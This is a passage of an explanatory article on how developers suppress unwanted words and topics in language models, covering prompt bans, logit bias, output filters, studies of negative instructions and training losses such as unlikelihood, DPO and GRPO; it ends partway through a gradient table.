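# Controlling what a language model says: prompts, training penalties on unwanted phrases, and the problem of false claims about people

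## How does a language model choose its words, and where can that choice be changed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and many other companies build products on them. These companies often want to stop a model from producing certain text, such as stock phrases, talk about a rival's products, or false accusations against real people. A developer can write the prohibition into the prompt, which is the text given to the model before it answers, or train the model further on examples marked as bad, so that the unwanted words become less likely. The two methods act on the prediction process at different points, which explains much of the difference in how well they work.

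### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with an ID number in the model's fixed vocabulary. The same word can appear as separate tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. For example, an OpenAI help page written around an older model gives the ID 2435 for "time" and 640 for "time" with a space in front.

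At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the sampling step, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and starts again.

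OpenAI's example starts with the words "Once upon a". The table below uses made-up logits for a vocabulary of only four tokens; a real model scores many thousands of tokens at every step.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability if " time" is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| " time" | 9 | 97.3% | 0% |
| " midnight" | 5 | 1.8% | 66.5% |
| " hill" | 4 | 0.7% | 24.5% |
| " dream" | 3 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

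As the last column shows, blocking " time" makes each remaining token about 37 times as likely, because softmax redistributes the blocked token's 97.3% in proportion to the probabilities the others already had. Any method that makes one word less likely also makes others more likely, and the developer rarely chooses which. With " time" blocked, the model in OpenAI's example continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

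### Where the probabilities come from

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, and training sets those numbers in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes how the pretrained GPT-3 might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam.

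Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same exercise on a much smaller set of curated examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Training on each example raises the probability of its words, and nothing in the data marks any text as bad. This is why CSET lists, as one limit of the standard method, that developers can't use it to train a model away from especially bad outputs.

Preference training adds the missing comparison by having people, or another model following written guidelines, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer then uses those choices to make the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

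In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the score. For vaguer aims such as "helpful and harmless", developers usually train a second model on human preferences and use its ratings as the score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

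### Four places to act

The prompt is the easiest place to change a model's choice of words. The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, divided into messages labeled by source. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come first, followed by the user's messages. A line in the system prompt such as "do not mention other airlines" is a negative instruction. Its tokens become part of the text from which the model computes every later logit, but the model's weights stay the same. The developer relies on earlier training to make those tokens lower the logits of unwanted words.

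Training is also supposed to make the model give the system prompt priority over the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels: root rules that nobody can override, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI uses "system" for its own messages and "developer" for those written by the company building the application. Elsewhere, "system prompt" usually means the latter. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system instruction to avoid content about real public figures and a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the model follows this ranking, it refuses.

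A developer's constraint does not always prevail over a user's request, because no separate piece of software enforces it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give the user's request too much weight, so that it overrides the constraint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. OpenAI has since reorganised that document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty, according to the October 2026 notice reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

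Anyone who can send requests to a model can write a prompt. A new instruction takes effect with the next request, and deleting the line removes it. Model makers also use prompts to change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant as a system prompt update. But Anthropic warns in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* that a request fails if an application edits the system prompt partway through a conversation and then sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it. It is safer to add a prohibition at the start of a new conversation.

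Changing the weights takes more work. The developer has to collect examples, run the training and test the result, which takes hours at best and often weeks. Fewer people can do it, too. The company that made the model can always retrain it. So can anyone with suitable hardware if the company has published the weights, as OpenAI did with its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Everyone else depends on a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI is closing its own. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs either. Their existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. Customers then have to use another model and suppress the same output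 again.

To undo a change to the weights, a developer goes back to a saved copy. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Developers cannot delete a single learned behavior from the new weights the way they could delete a line from a prompt, because a training run changes a great many numbers together. CSET notes that further fine-tuning can also remove the effects of earlier fine-tuning, sometimes by accident.

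A developer can change the logits before the sampling step picks a token. OpenAI's interface has offered a setting called logit_bias, which takes a list of token IDs with a number from -100 to 100 for each. According to OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* reference page, the software adds that number to the token's logit before the draw. A value of -100 effectively bans the token. Small values have little effect on a very likely token. In the table above, a bias of -1 on " time" would only lower its probability from 97.3% to 93.0%. The setting works on tokens, so a developer who wants to ban "time" has to list both of its IDs, and a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces has no single ID to list. Programs that run models with published weights can also block whole phrases during generation.

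Such intervention takes effect at once and ends when the developer removes the setting, but developers now have less access to it. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their makers have closed off much of the sampling step. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove two related settings whenever the model reasons: temperature, which controls how random the draw is, and top_p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so this always applies to it. Anthropic likewise tells developers to leave both settings out for Claude Fable 5.2. In 2025, Microsoft listed logit_bias among the settings that reasoning models did not support. Full control over sampling now belongs mainly to people who run a model on their own machines.

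The last place to control the output is after the model has finished, when a filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The filter may be a simple search for forbidden words or a second model trained to recognise, say, abusive language. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) sorts such controls into detection, flagging and redaction, and describes similar screens for the user's prompt. Any company whose software passes the model's answers to the reader can add a filter and switch it on or off immediately. Model makers also run their own filters, which customers must accept. For example, Anthropic's safety classifiers can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2, and the application then has to handle the refusal or pass the request to a different model. A filter doesn't improve the writing, so when it finds a problem, the application must cut the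 passage, withhold the answer or ask for another one. An application that normally displays text word by word also has to delay it while the filter checks it.

### Words, topics and truth

What a developer wants to prevent can be one of three quite different things, even when the instructions look alike on the page.

"Never write 'goblin'" is a rule about words. A string match, an automatic search for those six letters, can check whether the model complied. Someone has to decide beforehand whether "Goblins" and "hobgoblin" count, but after that the check takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. Such rules are common. OpenAI offers GPT-6 developers a sample prompt that tells the model to avoid "delve", "foster", "leverage" and a number of other stock expressions. The same prompt also forbids contrasts with an alternative that the user never raised. A string match can't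 detect violations of that rule, because they depend on what the user asked.

"Do not discuss our competitor" is a rule about a topic. Searching for the competitor's name misses "the other big supplier in town" and wrongly flags mentions of a customer with the same name. A person, or another model with written criteria, has to read the answer and judge what it is about. CSET notes that the people who rate answers for preference training can reasonably disagree, and so can these judges. For example, if a user asks whether a cheaper service exists and the model answers "yes", they might disagree about whether it has discussed the competitor.

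Banning a word does not necessarily keep a model off the subject, as an example on OpenAI's help page on logit bias shows. A recipe generator keeps suggesting pots to a cook who does not own one. After the developer bans the token for "pot", the recipe may call for a saucepan instead. OpenAI presents this as a success, and the ban does remove the word, but it would have failed if the developer had wanted to keep all mention of cookware out of the answer.

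Even a careful reader cannot always tell from the text alone whether a model has broken the rule "Do not state falsehoods about a person". The sentence "She resigned as treasurer after an inquiry into missing funds" may be true of one woman but false and damaging when written about another. Checking it requires evidence such as a court record, minutes or reliable reporting, and sometimes there is none. A specific false statement that a model presents as fact without support is called a fabrication, or hallucination. The model can instead give an answer such as "I don't know", which is called abstention.

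The process described above has no step that checks whether a claim is true. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models have no built-in way to verify whether their outputs are correct. Some products now let a model search the web or consult documents, which adds evidence to the text it reads, but the softmax formula still ranks tokens by their logits and has no separate term for truth. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* already lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an example of the errors OpenAI wants to reduce, and OpenAI's 2026 account of the document classes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A developer who adds "do not invent facts about people" to a system prompt is largely repeating an aim that the model's maker already had in training.

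The kind of check a rule needs limits which methods will work. A string can go into a prompt, a training set, a list of banned tokens or a filter. A judge's verdict can guide training or filter outputs, but a developer can't convert it into a list of token IDs to ban. Evidence about a particular person has to come from outside the model's output, and the developer who writes the rule usually can't foresee which people users will ask about.

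## What happens when a prompt tells a model not to say something?

An instruction not to say something doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency that led the developer to write the instruction is still there. The instruction has to outweigh that tendency in every answer.

An instruction not to say something has to identify what it forbids. "Do not say Paris" puts the word "Paris" into the prompt, and words that have just appeared in a text often appear again. A developer can describe the word instead ("do not name any city"), but the description still brings up the subject. Many people therefore suspect that such instructions make a model more likely to say what they forbid.

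Developers still use negative instructions. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts embedded in software, found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of the prompts. Negative instructions made up only 7% of all instructions and were almost always side conditions on some other task.

### How likely the word was without the ban

The most detailed measurements come from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___" (beans). To check that the answers were natural, Rana had a second language model fill in each blank without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

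Each prompt came in two versions. The first asked for exactly one English word, and the second added a line forbidding the natural answer by name. Rana drew 16 answers to the second version of each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted an answer as a violation if it contained the forbidden word as a whole word.

Rana's explanation rests on a quantity called semantic pressure, written P0. It is the probability that the model's answer begins with the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban:

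P0 = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the ways of writing the word (v), such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. The second factor is the probability that the next token does not continue the word, so longer words such as "Parisian" do not count.

The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model said it despite the ban. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 answers:

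p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a word with a P0 of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which σ converts to a violation rate of about 6%. For a word with a P0 of 0.9, the expression is −0.466 and the rate is about 39%. The table compares the curve with the rates Rana observed.

| Semantic pressure (P0) | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
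|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve shows averages. Prompts with the same P0 varied widely, and pressure explains only a modest part of the difference between answers. The curve reaches only about 45% when P0 is 1, so the ban worked more often than it failed even when the model would almost certainly have said the word without it.

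The task also made the ban hard to follow, because the forbidden word was the only good answer and the one-word limit ruled out paraphrases such as "the city on the Seine". In ordinary prose a model can usually pick a synonym or rephrase the sentence, so a ban on a stock phrase probably fails less often than the ban on "Paris" does here. A developer can first run the prompt without the ban and count how often the unwanted word appears, because a ban on a word that appears in nearly every answer needs more checking than a ban on a rare one.

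### What happens in the last layers

A language model computes its logits in a stack of layers (28 in this Qwen model). Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that represents the current position in the text. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, including the tokens of the ban, and a feed-forward network then processes the numbers at the current position.

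Rana counted a ban as failed if the model's answer contained the forbidden word when the model chose the most likely token at every step. This happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Rana also converted the residual stream after each layer into probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Through layer 21 (counting from 0), the forbidden word had a probability near zero whether or not the prompt contained a ban. Its probability rose only in layers 22 to 27, where the values for successful and failed bans diverged.

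Among prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the ban was 0.94 where the ban later failed and 0.93 where it worked. With the ban, the probability was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes. Both parts of the last layer contributed to this gap. The feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's logit in the failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes.

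To test whether these late layers cause the outcome, Rana ran 250 prompts with the ban. At one layer at a time, he or she replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from the run without the ban. Replacing it at any of layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In the successes, replacing it at layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38, undoing the ban. In the failures, replacing it at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely in those cases. But Rana chose the 250 prompts evenly across the pressure ranges, so an unusually large share of the failures were on low-pressure words, where this happens most.

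### Does naming a word make it more likely?

The ban raised the word's probability in about one prompt in six overall (27% of failures and 13% of successes). The rate is higher among failures partly because a prompt can only count as a failure if the word is likely with the ban in place. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but the model still said the word. In the other 33%, the ban lowered the probability by less or left it unchanged.

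Rana's figures imply that the ban cut the word's probability by an average of about 0.56 for the 903 prompts at the highest pressure. For the 1,004 prompts at the lowest pressure, the average changed by roughly 0.01 or less, because a few large increases cancelled out many tiny decreases. In this model, banning a word that was already unlikely therefore has almost no benefit and sometimes introduces the word.

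Attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" cannot explain why a ban fails, because the model did so in 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures. Rana had not checked the successes in the first version of the paper, which also contained errors in the pressure measure and the layer experiments. Rana reran everything for the current version, so figures quoted from the first are out of date.

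Two other studies take their names from a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. The first, *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), introduces ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts made from templates. Each prompt introduces a topic, says "do not mention" a certain word, and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The team measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, without having the models write answers.

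Mann and colleagues' measure does not support their conclusion that models become more likely to output a word after an instruction not to mention it. The measure compares the word's probability at a given distance from the ban with its probability when the longest filler follows the same ban. A positive score, which they call rebound, shows that a word is more likely soon after the prompt has named it than a thousand tokens later. That would probably be true of a word in any sentence. The team also defined a comparison with prompts that contained no ban, but did not use it for the rebound curves or the per-model results. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2, had not been trained to follow instructions.

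Rebound varied between models. It was small or negative in gpt-oss-20b, the newest large model in the set, whose average score was 10.7 bits below that of Bloom-560M. Each bit stands for a factor of two in probability. Filler text on the same topic produced the most rebound, and repetition produced the least. Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, one at a time in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and most of these were in the middle layers. Rana found the decisive changes in the late layers, but used a different model and a different measure, so the two results do not settle where a ban generally takes effect.

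In the second study, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) examined both the inside of the model and its answers. They gave 136 writing prompts covering 17 concepts to Llama 3.1 8B, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for the white bear. One version of each prompt had no added instruction, one asked the model to include the concept, and one told it not to mention the concept. Other versions banned a description of the concept or something unrelated, such as flowers.

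They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from the model's internal numbers. At layer 4, using the positions most closely associated with the concept, the average probe score was 0.07 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.88 when it banned the concept and 0.87 when it asked for it. The ban therefore did not erase the concept from the model's processing. Bans that described the concept without naming it also raised the score averaged over whole prompts, so the probes were detecting more than the word itself.

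The answers are harder to interpret. The model named the concept in 10% of answers when the prompt left it out, 48.3% when the prompt asked for it, and 0% when the prompt banned it. But for the last group, the researchers had excluded answers that broke the ban, leaving 375 of 408. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the rate with a ban was about 8%, slightly below the 10% when the prompt left the concept out.

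Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that banned concepts still influenced the text. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. On the study's scale of similarity in meaning, answers scored 0.275 with the plain prompt, 0.284 under a ban on the concept, and 0.299 under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. Since the unrelated ban raised the score more, the small increase under the ban on the concept cannot be attributed to naming it.

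Both white bear studies found that a forbidden word stays active inside the model. Neither shows that banning a word makes the model more likely to say it than if the prompt had never mentioned it, and Ramnauth and Scassellati say they did not find the strong form of the effect.

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words. This allows a direct test of a ban, because a model can do the same task with and without the list. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 Italian game cards to two open models, first asking only for a description and then adding the forbidden words. The share of descriptions that kept to the rules rose from 34.0% to 91.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and from 24.7% to 72.2% for gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched off.

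With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4% of cards, and its only violations were other words with the same root as a forbidden one. A model that writes out its reasoning can try out a wording before giving its answer, whereas Rana's model had to produce its single word immediately.

### Frontier models and long lists of instructions

The leading models of 2026 rarely break a simple word ban. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt asked for a piece of writing that followed 1 to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 types, and a program checked whether the model had followed each one. When the only instruction was to leave out one word, the models complied 98% of the time.

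| Instruction | Compliance when it stood alone | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Do not use digits | 99% | 83% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Do not use a given letter | 47% | 51% |

As prompts gained more instructions, models kept following the word ban better than almost any other instruction in the test, and they still followed it in 87% of prompts with eight or more instructions. Vasileva attributes this to the effort each rule takes. To write an exact number of sentences, a model has to keep count to the end, while a word ban only requires it to decide whether to use one word.

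An essay can leave out a word by chance, so the 98% does not measure how much the ban changed. If the forbidden word had little to do with the essay's topic, its semantic pressure was low and the test was easy. The Taboo cards are a better guide to difficult cases because they list obvious words, but those results cover only two small models.

Avoiding a banned letter was much harder, probably because most tokens contain several letters, so the model must have learned the spelling of every word it might use. When models attempted the task and failed, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. Most failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were instead explanations that the task was impossible, which contained the forbidden letter.

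Vasileva also wrote prompts with contradictory instructions to see which one the models would give up. When a ban on digits clashed with a request for numbers written as digits, the models obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never fulfilled the request. But when a required word contained a forbidden letter, they included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. How easily the model can carry out the particular rule matters more than whether the rule is negative. A general weakness at following negative instructions would not easily explain both results.

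A long prompt is still a risk because each added instruction is another chance to fail. Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances. A model that follows each of ten rules 95% of the time would follow all ten in about 60% of its answers. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, satisfied every instruction in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven instructions, and 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Asking the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference, but a second pass to check and correct the text helped a little.

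All of these rules are about words or form. Vasileva excluded any rule that a program could not check, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the same models obey a ban on a topic.

### Saying what to do instead

Prompt writers are often advised to replace "don't" with a positive instruction. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends giving the model its target first and keeping negative instructions for hard boundaries, such as never deleting files without confirmation. One of its examples is "Do not make the answer verbose", which rules out a fault without specifying the right length. Model makers do not always follow this advice. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6, for example, lists stock expressions to avoid.

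*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording. The researchers asked up to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off and Claude Opus 4.8, to answer 100 short questions at an exact length, and phrased the same length requirement in several ways. The table gives the results for the 11 models in the main analysis.

| Wording of the same rule | Compliance |
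|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

The positive version beat the plain "do not" by about ten percentage points, which supports the advice. But the last line contains two negatives and did as well as the positive version, and the two "avoid" sentences differ by 18 points. To look for other causes, Zhan and colleagues wrote two more positive versions and tested them on nine of the models. The original positive sentence scored 54.9%. A longer one scored 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% of the weaker "avoid" sentence. Much of the apparent harm from negative wording may therefore come from long sentences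 that put the number near the end. When the researchers asked for a strict data format instead of a word count, wording still mattered, but its effect was in a different direction.

An instruction about word count can be phrased positively or negatively without changing its meaning, but "Do not use 'delve'" has no positive equivalent, because a list of permitted words would be too long to write down. The closest substitute is a description of the style the developer wants, which is a different instruction and may not keep the word out. To avoid naming the word, Rana suggests a positive version ("use only general geographic terms") or a ban on the whole category, but did not test either.

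One study, *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared telling a model not to say something with giving it a plan to follow instead. The researchers wanted training examples in which a model reasons its way to an answer, but the model writing them could already see the answer and tended to reason backward from it. They tried telling it not to reveal the answer until the end. They also tried having it first outline abstract steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then follow the outline.

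They scored the results on two measures, both of which are better when lower. The first was how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. The second was how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token, which indicates how much the answer influenced the text.

| Prompt | Word overlap | Dependence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 |
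| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 |

The ban removed a few words but left the reasoning more dependent on the answer than before. A more forceful ban, with threats, did no better. The outline reduced both scores, but it also gave the model an extra stage of work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of positive wording. Still, it is the clearest evidence here for the tutorial's advice, and it concerns a broader goal than avoiding individual words. Peng and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had only counted words, because the ban slightly reduced that count.

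### What an obeyed ban costs

A model can follow a ban and give a worse answer as a result. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small restrictions to 40 ordinary requests for explanations and advice, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". Seven models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time. But judges who compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model.

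In a sample from three of the models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, and ten human evaluators confirmed the loss. Side-by-side comparison showed a 23% drop, but a judge model that scored each answer separately found a drop of only 3.5%. A developer who adds a ban and then looks only at the new answers could easily miss the loss.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trace the problem to instruction training, because the same bans had small and inconsistent effects on versions of the models without it. They argue that this training ties good answers to a familiar format, and that a model gives a short reply when it can't use that format. Banning commas or "the" is an extreme case, but suppressing an opening such as "Certainly!" also caused a 40% loss in the most fragile model. The seven models were mostly small, and the only closed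 one was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so the size of the loss in current frontier models is unknown.

The models playing Taboo showed a similar weakness. People guessed the hidden word from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote when told not to use the forbidden words, compared with 38% when software blocked those words during generation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the models overcautious and their descriptions vague.

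Applying the ban in a second request largely recovers the lost content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three of the models answer freely and then asked them to rewrite the result without commas or without "the". Llama 3.1 8B's answers kept 96% of their original length this way, compared with 49% when the ban was part of the first request. Mistral 7B's went from 52% to 91%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 13% to 59%. This method requires a second request to the model for every answer, so the user waits longer.

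## How does training push an unwanted phrase down, and where does the probability go?

Training can weaken a model's tendency to produce an unwanted phrase, which an instruction in a prompt would otherwise have to outweigh in every answer. The training software uses a loss, a formula that turns the model's probabilities into a single number, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that number. Losses that penalise unwanted text differ in how strongly they lower its probability and in what becomes more likely instead. Some can ruin a model's ordinary writing.

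### Five ways to penalise a text

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of a good example. The simplest penalty reverses the sign. For an unwanted token c, it minimises

L = log p(c)

*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) calls this loss negative likelihood. The loss has no lower limit. Cutting p(c) from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by as much as cutting p(c) from 1 to 0.01, so training can keep lowering the loss by suppressing a token that the model would almost never write. These reductions can outweigh everything the good examples contribute.

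The unlikelihood loss removes this incentive:

L = −log(1 − p(c))

It reaches its minimum of zero when p(c) is zero, and it is already close to zero when p(c) is small. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely token, an average of 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added the penalty to ordinary training at every position:

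L = −log p(x) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here x is the correct next token, the sum runs over the other tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a second version, the model writes its own continuation and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 updates with this version substantially reduced the repetition. A developer can use the same loss to suppress a stock phrase by penalising its tokens.

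Neither loss names a replacement for the unwanted token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model supply one. Their loss is

L = log(1 + exp(s(c) − s(a)))

where s(c) is the logit of the unwanted token and s(a) is the logit of an alternative, drawn at random from the model's most likely other tokens according to their probabilities. Minimising the loss lowers the first logit, raises the second and puts no direct pressure on the rest. Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the procedure. After training, the model wrote new texts, a classifier labeled them good or bad, and the labeled texts joined the training set for another round. A single round beat most of the rival methods at avoiding toxic replies, avoiding contradictions and holding open-ended conversations, and further rounds improved the results.

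Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares whole answers. It needs a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

In this formula, π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before training, and σ is the S-shaped function from Rana's curve. The number β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a change. DPO became popular because it learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Once the model separates a pair clearly, that pair has little further effect on the weights.

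In reinforcement learning, the penalty is part of the reward. A developer could give a reward of 1 to an answer without the phrase and 0 to an answer that contains it. Training then typically maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities (π) have moved from those of the frozen copy (π₀). The software usually compares each reward with the average. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that training therefore pushes down answers that score below average, even when no reward is negative.

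Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers contains the phrase, that answer gets a weight of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. If all four contain it, the rewards are equal, so every weight is zero and the group provides no training signal. The method can therefore work only on a model that already avoids the phrase some of the time.

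### Which token takes the blame

Most unwanted phrases consist of several tokens, and the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. In "a rich tapestry of", for example, made-up probabilities might be 0.1 for "rich", 0.3 for "tapestry", and 0.95 for "of". Once the model has written "a", it completes the phrase with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 3%. Pushing any one of the three probabilities to zero would eliminate the phrase. But a penalty on "rich" also discourages "a rich source of protein", and a penalty on "of" still allows "a rich tapestry that".

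Zhang and colleagues say that a token should ideally count as bad only if the text up to and including it is no longer acceptable. In the example, the bad token would be "tapestry". In their experiments they used a simpler rule and marked every token of an unwanted phrase as bad, including the first, because they assumed that good replacements begin differently. Adolphs and colleagues likewise penalise every token of a bad example. DPO and GRPO judge whole answers, so they don't identify which tokens are bad. Final token preference optimisation, a method designed for long lists of phrases, trains on only one token for each violation.

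When a developer marks all three tokens, which one changes most depends on the loss. The unlikelihood loss pushes a token's logit down with a force equal to the token's probability, so it pushes hardest on "of" (0.95) and only weakly on "rich" (0.1). Negative likelihood pushes with a force of one minus the probability, so it pushes hardest on "rich" (0.9) and only weakly on "of" (0.05). Neither loss pushes hardest on "tapestry". *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies the strong push on high-probability tokens as a hazard of unlikelihood training. These tokens are often prepositions, punctuation and the ends of fixed expressions, and penalizing them heavily makes the writing less fluent.

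Suppressing a single word can require marking many tokens. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists eight tokens for one swear word and its forms in an experiment on offensive language.

### Who gains when a token loses

Suppose the unwanted token c has a probability of 0.6 and three acceptable tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The gradient of the loss on a logit is how fast the loss rises as that logit rises, and training moves the logit in the direction that lowers the loss. For the unlikelihood loss, the gradient is p(c) on the unwanted token and −p(j) × p(c)/(1 − p(c)) on any other token j. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives the same result for a set of rejected tokens. In this example, p(c)/(1 − p(c)) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

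The table shows the gradients and the probabilities after one and three steps, where each step subtracts the full gradient from the logits. The last column shows the probabilities after deleting the unwanted token and rescaling the others.

| Token | Start | Gradient | After one step | After three steps | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0 |
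| A | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

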